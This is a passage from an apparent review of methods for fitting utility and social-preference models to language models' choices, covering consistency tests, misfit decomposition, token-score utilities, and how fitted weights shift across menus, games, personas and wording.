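Temperature also changes what a fitted precision means. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a logit model to language models' choices between hotel rooms. They argue that temperature 0 is compatible with a random-utility model because the random term represents unobserved differences between dilemmas, not variation between replies to the same dilemma. That reading is legitimate, but it means that a low precision at temperature 0 reflects how badly the formula fits across menus. At temperature 1, precision also reflects chance variation between replies, so precisions fitted at the two temperatures aren't comparable.

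### Testing the frequencies

If replies vary, the experimenter can test whether their frequencies could have come from some random-utility model, without choosing a formula. In such a model, each reply follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) develops such a test for choices on budget lines. The test was designed for populations of consumers, but it applies equally to repeated replies from one language model.

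In the earlier example, with prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1), the two budget lines cross, so part of each lies below the other. A model that follows a single ranking can choose from the lower part in at most one of the two rounds. If its replies come from a mixture of rankings, the shares of replies on the two lower parts can't add up to more than 1. No mixture can therefore explain a model that chooses from the lower part in 70 percent of replies on one line and 50 percent on the other.

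A model that picks a point uniformly at random on every line passes the random-utility test, because each lower stretch is a third of its line and the shares add up to only two thirds. More generally, its choices look exactly like those of a chooser that prefers to spend a fixed share of its points on itself, with a new share drawn at random for each reply. It passes even though it would nearly always fail the GARP test on a demanding set of lines. Passing means only that some mixture of preferences could produce the observed frequencies, and that mixture may have no main preference.

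A similar condition applies to menus of separate options. Suppose a model takes A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 80 percent of replies. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so if the replies came from a fixed mix of rankings, the three shares could add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.4. With more options there are many more conditions, because 25 options have about 10²⁵ possible rankings.

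Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, ran such tests on choices by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their method took about two minutes, while existing methods hadn't finished after 24 hours. Neither model's choice frequencies could have come from a random-utility model, though DeepSeek's were significantly closer to frequencies that could. A logit model with a fixed utility for each option is a random-utility model, so it can't fit these choices exactly, whatever formula supplies the utilities.

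A model that passes may still have several preferences instead of one noisy one. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, looks for a small number of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained. For language models, a simpler check is to ask two similar questions in one conversation. Suppose a model chooses (9, 4) over (10, 10) half the time and (19, 14) over (20, 20) half the time. If it makes both harmful choices in about a quarter of conversations, chance alone could explain them. If it makes both in about half, it is probably either spiteful in only some conversations or copying its first answer.

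### Splitting the misfit

Any misfit left after accounting for chance comes from either inconsistency or a wrong formula. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) separate the two and measure them on the same scale in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*.

For each round, researchers find the cheapest option, at that round's prices, that the formula scores at least as high as the chosen one. They divide its cost by what the chooser spent. A ratio of 1 means the formula explains the choice. A ratio of 0.8 means that, according to the formula, the chooser could have done just as well by spending 20 percent less. To combine the rounds, one can subtract each ratio from 1, square the differences, average them and take the square root. The best-fitting parameters are those that make this result smallest.

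They then measure inconsistency without any formula, using an index proposed by Varian. Like the CCEI, it shrinks budgets until the contradictions disappear, but it can cut each round's budget by a different amount. The index is the smallest combined cut that removes the contradictions. Halevy and colleagues prove that it equals the misfit of the best-fitting well-behaved utility function.

For one direction of the proof, if each budget is cut by a function's shortfall, that function explains every remaining comparison, so no contradictions are left. Varian's cuts are the smallest that remove all contradictions, so they can't exceed the cuts for any particular function. The other direction uses an extension of Afriat's theorem, by which some function explains any choices that pass GARP after the cuts. A formula's misfit is therefore the inconsistency plus an extra amount, the misspecification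 caused by considering only that formula.

The table compares a consistent chooser with an inconsistent one. The consistent chooser always gives away half of its 100 points, so it takes (50, 25) at prices of (1, 2) and (25, 50) at (2, 1). The inconsistent one makes the contradictory choices from the earlier example, (20, 40) and (40, 20), at the same prices. For each chooser, the table shows two fits of the formula with alpha and beta, one allowing any values and one restricting alpha to zero or more.

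| Chooser | Alpha | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives half | Any value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives half | Zero or more | 0.177 | 0 | 0.177 |
| Contradictory | Any value | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Contradictory | Zero or more | 0.316 | 0.141 | 0.175 |

The best unrestricted fit for both choosers has a beta of 2/3 and an alpha of −1/3. The restriction moves alpha to zero, which gives (25, 50) a score of 25. The allocation (25, 25) has the same score but costs only 75 points. This shortfall of 0.25 in one of the two rounds gives a misfit of 0.177. For the contradictory chooser, cutting one of the two budgets by 20 percent removes the contradiction, which gives 0.141.

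The second and third rows have nearly the same total misfit, at 0.177 and 0.200. But the chooser that gives half is perfectly consistent and needs a different formula, while most of the other chooser's misfit would remain under any formula. The split also measures the harm done by forcing a parameter to be positive, as Cook and colleagues did by estimating its logarithm.

In human data, the wrong formula usually accounts for more of the misfit than inconsistency does. In a 2016 presentation of the method, Halevy and colleagues applied it with a two-parameter formula to 47 people's choices about risk. One person was fully consistent but had a misfit of 0.132. Another was slightly inconsistent, with a score of 0.029, and had a total misfit of only 0.056. In their own experiment with 203 students, misspecification made up more than 90 percent of the misfit for three quarters of the students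 they could analyze. That group includes 92 fully consistent students, whose misfit can only come from misspecification, and about half of the rest.

The method treats each choice as final, so it counts random variation between a language model's replies as inconsistency. Halevy and colleagues named adding a random component as their next step. The method also requires budget lines, but they offer a coarser version for other menus. This version counts the choices where the formula ranks some available option above the one taken. The smallest count that any ranking can achieve measures inconsistency, and the formula's excess over that count measures misspecification.

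If each menu is repeated, this count can also include misses due to chance. Suppose a model answers 20 two-option menus 50 times each. Predicting its most frequent answer to each menu gets 900 of the 1,000 replies right, the most any fixed prediction can. The best ranking of the options gets 870 right, and the best-fitting formula gets 780. Of the formula's 220 misses, 100 are due to chance, 30 to inconsistency and 90 to the formula itself.

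### Predicting new menus

A formula can also fit because it rules out very little. In the first row of the table, the misfit is zero because the fitted formula gives the same top score to (100, 0), (50, 25) and every point between them on the budget line. In a new round at prices of (1, 3), the chooser that gives half takes (50, 16⅔), but the formula gives its top score to (100, 0). A forecast based on the formula would be twice the number of points the chooser actually keeps.

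Halevy and colleagues tested their method against the more common one, which picks the parameters whose predicted choices lie closest to the actual ones. They fitted both to each student's choices on 22 budget lines, then gave the student nine new pairs of options for which the two sets of parameters predicted different choices. Their method predicted 54.0 percent of the 1,827 choices correctly, and the common one predicted the other 46.0 percent. The advantage is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. Their method's share rose to 62.5 percent for 29 students whose choices implied that they preferred extremes to mixtures. That may matter for language models' allocation choices, since GPT-3.5 often chose the ends of the line when Chen and colleagues listed the options.

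A wrong formula can still forecast well. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compared a popular formula for choices under risk with forecasts that assumed no formula, which served as an approximate upper limit. The formula predicted almost as well. For spite, this suggests that a beta could be a useful summary even if the true ranking does not have two straight segments. But the new menus have to include the kind that the formula might get wrong. Testing on dictator games alone would not expose a wrong beta.

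### Reading token scores as utilities

With an open-weight model, whose internal scores anyone can inspect, an experimenter can avoid chance altogether. Buchanan and Foster had models choose between two investments with a one-token answer and read the scores of the tokens "A" and "B" as utilities. The scores are fixed for a given prompt, so any departure from a fitted formula must come from the formula or the layout. For the five closed models in the study, they sampled each answer many times at temperature 1. They then ran six checks:

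- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity tests whether two identical investments get equal probabilities.
- Monotonicity tests whether an investment with a higher return and less risk gets the higher probability.
- Transitivity tests whether a model that ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C.
- Continuity tests whether a model passes through indifference as one investment gradually changes from worse than a reference investment to better.
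- Independence of irrelevant alternatives tests whether the odds between two investments stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

Every model scored a perfect 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other four scores, where 1 is also perfect.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
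| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
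| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models are coherent about the economic content of a menu but sensitive to features that should be irrelevant. A model's ranking of investments is fairly stable, but the strength of its preference is not. The independence score equals 2/(1 + f), where f is the factor by which the odds changed when a worthless option was added to the menu. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 therefore means the odds changed fifteenfold, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 means they changed by only 17 percent.

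The near-perfect transitivity scores were computed after correcting for order, so scores from a single prompt would be lower. Buchanan and Foster also play down the low reflexivity scores, arguing that it doesn't matter which of two identical investments a model picks. But the same order bias can decide a choice between options that are nearly as good as each other. These are the menus that pin down a parameter, and the paper's appendix recommends concentrating repeated queries on them. A search for the point at which a model stops accepting a smaller payoff to hurt someone would be exposed to this bias, because the model is nearly indifferent around that point.

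A two-part formula that rewards return and penalizes risk explained between 89 and 98 percent of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. Buchanan and Foster also tested the estimator by training Llama 3.1 8B to have one of two chosen levels of risk aversion, then estimating that level from menus the model had not seen in training. The estimates were 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but each is about four standard errors from its estimate. The estimates are still close to the targets, and researchers could test estimates of spite the same way, by training a model to have a known negative beta and checking whether their menus and fitting method recover it.

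### Dollar judgments about a person

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favorable result with a different task in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a person's preferences and asked two types of question. In one, the models had to estimate the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they saw two offers with prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

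Suppose a model says someone would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and at most $340 for flight B, which costs $260. Buying A would leave the person $100 better off and buying B $80, so B's price would have to fall by $20 to make the offers equal. If the model, when asked directly what change in B's price would make them equal, says B could cost $30 more, its answers are $50 apart and favor different flights.

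Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, in separate conversations. They then looked for the dollar values that best reproduced the average answers. Each item could have any value, so a poor formula for how people value legroom or location could not cause a misfit. Averaging more replies also reduces the effect of chance but not persistent disagreement. They rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values explained the answers in all nine combinations of domain and description for five models, and in four for Qwen.

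| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Question types disagree | They favor opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
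| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The misfit is the typical error as a share of the listed prices. The last two columns give the share of 48 comparisons in which answers to the two types of question differed by more than chance would explain, and the share in which they clearly favored different offers. Answers to the same type of question were sometimes inconsistent too. When Ford and colleagues compared two offers directly and then through an intermediate one, the results differed significantly in 6 to 69 percent of cases, depending on the model, though the preferred offer rarely changed.

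Qwen had the largest misfit on hotels, so its few rejections don't show that it was the most consistent model. More likely, its replies varied more, which makes any disagreement harder to establish with 15 replies. The hotel misfits are also high partly because there were only three rooms, so three values had to account for 23 average answers per description, while the flights had up to 19 values for 38 answers.

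The formula still assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every question. Someone with a firm budget of $500 might pay at most $500 for either of two rooms, yet prefer one of them enough to pay $80 more for it when both cost well under $500. These preferences are consistent, but Ford and colleagues' test would reject them. The researchers acknowledge that their model excludes such budget limits. The rejections are therefore stronger evidence against a single dollar scale than against a single ranking. Only the comparisons that favored opposite offers directly challenge the ranking.

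### Why both results can hold

The two studies tested different models on different tasks. Buchanan and Foster studied a model's own choices, always between labeled options. Ford and colleagues studied a model's estimates of what someone else would pay, and compared its answers to two types of question. A model can rank investments consistently for itself and still misjudge, in varying ways, how much a traveler would pay for a shorter flight.

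In both studies, the order of the options was more consistent than the size of the differences between them. Choices between investments rarely formed cycles, but the odds of choosing each investment shifted when a useless option was added. The dollar judgments disagreed in most comparisons for five of the six models, but clearly favored opposite offers in at most one comparison out of eight.

A beta is an exchange rate, so it depends on sizes as well as the order of preference. A logit fit infers it partly from how often a model takes each option, and that measure of preference strength proved unstable. Bracketing beta with menus that set (10, 10) against (9, 4) and (9, 6) relies only on which option the model prefers, provided that the model gives the same answer whichever option comes first. Bracketing gives a wider range than a logit estimate with a small standard error, but it doesn't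 require a model's odds to mean the same thing from one menu to the next.

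## Whether the parameters survive a change of wording, role or task

Tight bounds on a model's beta from one set of menus do not show whether the value applies to any other task. In October 2026, Abels and colleagues tested this by fitting one utility function to the same models' choices on menus and in games against another player. They used the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B (Google), Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) and Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba).

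### One function for menus and games

Every option in the study has a payoff for the model, a payoff for the other party and an environmental outcome, such as the state of a shared resource, which the prompts give in separate units. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the function is

U = M × [(1 − A) × own + A × other] − D × |own − other| + N × environment

M is the weight on payoffs, and A is the share of that weight that goes to the other party, from 0 to 1. N is the weight on the environment. D is the weight on the gap between the two payoffs, positive if the chooser prefers smaller gaps and negative if it prefers larger ones. The absolute values of M, D and N add up to 1, since only their ratios affect the ranking.

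Abels and colleagues adapted ten established choice instruments and designed five more, which together contain 220 menus. The instruments include the slider, the equality equivalence test and 50 budget lines for dividing tokens with a passive recipient. In others, the model trades off its own payoff against a donation to an environmental cause.

In the games, the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens a round and chose a number from 0 to 10.

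- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner.
- In the collective-risk game, contributions guard against a loss. If the two players together fall short of a threshold, they may lose part of what they kept.
- In the common-pool game, the number is effort spent drawing on a shared stock. More total effort lowers the return on each unit, and the stock can collapse.

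Each game had 500 scenarios of one to five rounds, with different returns and starting payoffs. The prompt included the partner's rule, for example that the partner would copy the model's last choice.

A low contribution in a five-round game can come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to think about later rounds. To keep the two apart, the researchers fitted five behavioral terms together with the weights. The probability of an action is

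P(action) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(far) + ω × P(near)] + ε / 11

P(far) and P(near) are both logit choices, but P(far) counts all remaining rounds, with a discount factor for later ones, and P(near) counts only the current round. Both include a choice precision and a bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action. The term ω is the chance that the model considers only the current round, and ε is the chance that it picks one of the eleven actions at random. The menus have no later rounds, so the researchers fitted only a choice precision and a lapse rate for them. They estimated all parameters with Bayesian methods, which combine the observed choices with prior assumptions, and their priors favored near-optimal play.

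### Where spite would end up

With the environment held fixed, the function is a restricted version of Charness and Rabin's:

ρ = A + D/M

σ = A − D/M

The weights rho and sigma add up to 2A, and A can't be negative, so they can't both be below zero. If rho is negative, sigma must be at least as far above zero, which describes someone who harms people with less and helps people with more. The function therefore can't represent a chooser with both weights at −0.5. When ahead, that chooser wants a wider gap, which requires a negative D, and when behind it wants a narrower one, which requires a positive D. A fit to choices in both positions would tend to settle near A = 0 and D = 0, the values of a selfish chooser.

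The common-pool game lets a spiteful model lower its partner's payoff at its own expense. If the partner puts in 4 units of effort in the last round of one version, the model earns the most by putting in 7, which pays the model 19.8 tokens and the partner 15.6. Putting in 8 pays them 19.6 and 14.8. The model would then give up 0.2 tokens to reduce the payoff of a partner who is already behind by 0.8, which requires a beta below −1/3. If the researchers let A fall below zero, the choices they already have would test for spite.

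### Different answers from menus and games

With no persona in the prompt, all three models weighted their own and the other's payoff about equally on the menus (A was about 0.5), but A was close to zero in all three games. D was near zero in both settings, so rho and sigma both fell from about 0.5 on the menus to about zero in the games. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, and in the common-pool game it was close to zero for every model.

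Differences in A can have a large effect in the public goods game. Suppose that in the last round the partner contributes 5 tokens, and each token returns 0.7 to its contributor and 0.8 to the other player. The model's eleven options, with its own payoff listed first, run from (14, 8.5) if it contributes nothing to (11, 16.5) if it contributes everything, and all lie on one budget line. A chooser with an A of 0.5 contributes everything because each token raises the total payoff by 0.5, while a chooser with an A of zero contributes nothing.

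Poor planning can't explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the function fitted to the menus to predict only the final rounds, when there was nothing left to plan. Each model still earned more for itself than predicted in every game. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where their choices left the partner with little.

The study doesn't show which feature of the task changed the weight. The menus have a passive recipient, while the games have a partner who follows an announced rule and may therefore seem more like a program than a person. The games also make the model weigh several goals at once. Each game had only one description, so the researchers list sensitivity to wording as untested.

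### Recovering a planted preference

The persona runs help to rule out a less interesting explanation for the gap, that one of the two methods can't register certain preferences. The researchers wrote 24 short descriptions of what the model cares about, without using numbers, and compared the fitted weights with the intended ones. The table gives estimates averaged across the models and, in the middle column, also across the games.

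| Planted preference | Intended | Games | Menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, only own payoff counts | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| A, only the other's payoff counts | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| D, avoid gaps above all | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| D, seek gaps above all | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| D, seek gaps as one of two goals | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| M, only payoffs count | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |

Both methods recover a planted A at either extreme. The menus can therefore detect a selfish model and the games can detect a generous one, so the drop in A from 0.5 to zero reflects a difference in behavior. The menus are less reliable for the environmental weight. Personas with no environmental goal still received an average weight of 0.209 on the menus, compared with 0.029 in the games, so part of the difference in that weight may come from the methods themselves.

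The estimates separated intermediate preferences poorly. Intended values of one third and one half for M gave nearly the same average estimate in the games, 0.471 and 0.484. When the intended D was −0.5, both methods found a weaker taste for inequality than intended. The model may have followed a half-strength instruction loosely, or the method may have pulled the estimate toward zero. Training a model to have a known parameter, as Buchanan and Foster do, gives a more exact target than describing the preference in a paragraph. The same problem would affect tests for mild spite, since they may underestimate a weak preference.

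The estimate of −0.988 doesn't show that the method can detect spite, because a chooser that seeks inequality also values being behind. A chooser that cares only about the gap takes (9, 4) over (10, 10), as a spiteful one does. But it also takes (5, 10) over (4, 6), because it prefers a gap of 5 to a gap of 2, and it is indifferent between (0, 20) and (20, 0). None of the 24 personas asked the model to lower the other's payoff for its own sake.

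### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues also used the weights and behavioral terms fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with predictions based on an ideal player who had exactly the preferences in the persona's description and almost never made a mistake.

The transferred models predicted the action taken at least as often as the ideal player did in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. They did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool game, and for Muse when a fit from the common-pool game was used to forecast public goods choices. They also gave the observed choices higher probability in every transfer, but this is easy to achieve because the ideal player almost never errs and so gives almost no probability to any action except its best one. Results were mixed on a stricter measure,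 which compared the payoffs and environmental outcomes implied by the forecasts with the actual ones. Fits from the collective-risk game always did better than the ideal player on this measure, and forecasts of public goods choices from the common-pool game always did worse.

Weights fitted in one game correlated with weights fitted in another about as strongly as the intended values did, and sometimes more strongly. Weights from the menus generally correlated less strongly, particularly for M and N.

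These forecasts average over 23 personas, and the persona's description was in the prompt in both games, so part of the consistency between games comes from the instruction. The evidence about the models' own tendencies is more limited, but it also suggests consistency across games. Without a persona, A was near zero in all three games for all three models.

### Personas and a repeated sentence

The personas in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) describe people instead of preferences. Ma had ten models play 10,000 dictator games each, with age, sex, income, occupation, personality type and other traits drawn at random for every game. Most models' gifts clustered at nothing and at half of the amount available. In human experiments, about 36 percent of people give nothing and 17 percent give half, and the other gifts are more spread out.

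Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts that dictators' gifts cluster at two amounts, because a dictator gives nothing when beta is below 0.5 and half when it is above. A gift therefore shows only whether beta is above or below 0.5. A persona that moves beta from 0.48 to 0.52 would change the gift from nothing to half, while one that moves it from −1 to 0.4 would leave the gift unchanged.

The direction of the personas' effects also varied across models. A higher household income raised giving in the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and lowered it in the Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Describing the player as a woman raised giving in the largest Llama 3.1 model but had no significant effect in Llama 3.1 70B. Ma analyzed only games in which the model worked out both payoffs correctly. The share of such games ranged from 96 percent for Llama 3.1 70B to 5 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, and a weight on payoffs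 means little for a model that usually gets them wrong.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's offers even when it adds no information. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, used two versions of an ultimatum prompt. Both told the model at the start to respond as if it were human, and one repeated the instruction near the end. The repetition raised offers in seven of ten models, although the money and rules were the same.

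### Stakes and counterparts

The same study varied the pot from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Unlike a Fehr-Schmidt dictator, a proposer in the ultimatum game can reasonably offer a smaller share of a larger pot if it expects responders to accept less. In the human experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied, the share offered fell as the pot grew. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell steadily. DeepSeek-R1's share was flat above the smallest pot, and the other eight models' shares moved up and down.

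| Model | Average ultimatum offer | Gives less in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest pot |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |
| People | 19% | Not tested |

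Five models gave more in the dictator game, where the receiver cannot refuse, than in the ultimatum game, where the receiver can. No weight on the receiver's payoff can explain this if the model expects larger offers to be at least as likely to be accepted as smaller ones, because the risk of refusal can then only raise its offer. The prompts may explain the difference, since both advise offering the minimum but the ultimatum prompt gives a longer argument for doing so.

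Nine of the ten models made lower ultimatum offers when told that they already had 493 rupees. People's offers hardly changed with their earlier earnings. If anything, an inequality-averse proposer has reason to offer more when it starts out richer.

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models propose splits of 10 to 10,000 dollars. The models proposed either on their own behalf or as advisers to a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. The table gives the average offer as a percentage of the pot and the change in percentage points for each condition, from a regression that includes all three. Changes of less than 2 points are within sampling error.

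| Model | Average offer | Pot ten times larger | Advising a person | Responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | −4.8 | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2 | +5.7 | −1.1 | −23.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | +0.1 | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9 | −15.6 | −5.3 | +12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1 | −6.0 | −71.6 | −1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | −5.5 | +0.9 | +6.6 |

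A chooser may have good reason to care more about a person's payoff than about an AI's. Four of the models were more generous to people than to AIs, but Gemma 3 offered people 24 points less than it offered AIs. Llama 3.3 offered nearly all of a 10-dollar pot when it played for itself against another AI, but very little when it advised a person. Its generosity can't be only a precaution against refusal, because the lowest share it would accept averaged 10 percent.

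The models also played as responders, stating the smallest share they would accept. Llama 3.2 demanded at least half in most conditions, which no finite alpha can produce. When it answered for itself and the proposer was another AI, its threshold estimated from the regression was about 23 percent of 10 dollars, which implies an alpha of about 0.42, and about 4 percent of 1,000 dollars, which implies an alpha of about 0.04.

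Most models gave nearly the same answer each time within a given condition. The size of the pot alone explained at most 37 percent of the variation in any model's offers. Pot size, the pairing of players and their interaction together explained 84 to 94 percent for four of the six models, but only 29 percent for GPT-5 mini and 14 percent for Mistral. The models' explanations were less informative than their offers. Many models still used the language of fairness after they moved away from equal splits, and some described the one-shot game as a case for tit-for-tat.

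### Stated principles and unused rankings

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, measured a model's deviation, the difference between how often it endorses a principle and how often its choices in concrete scenarios follow that principle. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several scenarios. For example, a model that endorses equal pay in 80 percent of replies and chooses it in 60 percent of scenarios would have a deviation of 0.2.

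The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On equality and fairness, it was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini, and on reciprocity it was 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.29 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it declined to take sides on so many general questions. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should follow contribution. When a colleague who had contributed less demanded an equal bonus, GPT-4.1 attributed the demand to self-interest. When the prompt said "you" had contributed less, GPT-4.1 explained the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure.

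Some of these deviations are compatible with a single preference. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one person to save five. It also chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to spare five, but refused to swerve into two to spare five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a switch to a different principle. However, a chooser who treats a death it causes as three times as bad as one it allows would give all three answers.

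The strongest evidence that a good fit in one task may mean little in another comes from Zhou and Ackerman. Their rankings predicted choices well, but models didn't write better for outcomes they ranked highly in any of the 28 combinations of model and writing task. On the same tasks, models did write better when they were simply urged to do well, or when they were told they were world-class instead of skilled.

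Judges rated the models' work lower when success would fund something plainly harmful. Even after the researchers removed refusals, judges preferred this work to work written with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen causes that the models had probably been trained to avoid. The models therefore responded to those consequences, but not to differences in their own rankings of countries, religions, animals and policies. Nobody has run the same experiment with a fitted weight on another player's payoff.

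### Three readings of the shifts

These shifts could mean that a model has one preference that each task measures with error, several preferences that different contexts elicit, or no preference over payoffs, only learned responses to familiar kinds of questions. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Change | One preference with error | Preferences called up by context | Learned responses |
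|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same payoffs | Same weight on average | Same weight, unless the situation seems different | Choices can shift with any wording |
| New task | Same weight on average | Same weight in similar situations, another elsewhere | No weight carries over reliably |
| New payoffs, same setting | Choices follow the payoffs | Choices follow the payoffs | Choices stay near the usual answer |

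In Abels and colleagues' study, A was lower in the games than on the menus for every model and every game, whereas random error would push estimates up in some tasks and down in others. The persona runs show that both methods can detect selfishness and generosity. A single preference is still a reasonable description of the three games alone, where the weight on the partner stayed near zero under quite different rules. It is also compatible with some jumps in dictator gifts, because a small change can shift the gift sharply when beta is near 0.5.

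The idea that context calls up different preferences explains the gap between menus and games, and the regularity that Araujo and Uhlig found once they accounted for the pot and the players. It also fits Cook and colleagues' finding that advisers and players made different offers, and it is close to Gu and colleagues' account, in which a model infers from the scenario which principle applies. However, the idea can explain any shift after the fact. Araujo and Uhlig's fullest regression has eight coefficients for sixteen combinations of pot and players, so a good fit is not surprising. The idea would have more support if a researcher named the relevant features of the context in advance and then predicted the weight in a new context. The common-pool game came closest to such a test, since the same low A appeared there as in the other two games.

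Learned responses best explain why models' choices shift when neither the payoffs nor the situation changes. GPT-3.5 became far less consistent when Chen and colleagues inverted the wording of its exchange rates, and offers rose when Polachek and colleagues repeated a sentence. DeepSeek-R1 recalled in its printed reasoning that "in many experiments, proposers tend to offer around 30-40%". Zhou and Ackerman's null result also fits, since a learned habit of answering questions about outcomes consistently need not affect anything else. But remembered answers can't explain all the behavior in the games. In the collective-risk and common-pool games, a selfish player's best action changes from one scenario to the next, and the models could not have earned as much as they did without responding to the numbers. They may have learned to treat any game as a problem of maximizing their own score.

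An experimenter could separate the three readings by presenting the same allocations in two ways. The last round of the public goods game described above offers eleven allocations from (14, 8.5) to (11, 16.5), and the prompt could present them as a game or as a bare list. A model with one preference would choose the same allocation both times. A model whose weight depends on context might give everything in the list and nothing in the game, but it should stop giving in the list if each token brought the partner 0.2 instead of 0.8, because giving would then lower the total. A model that repeats a familiar answer would give the same number of tokens at either rate.
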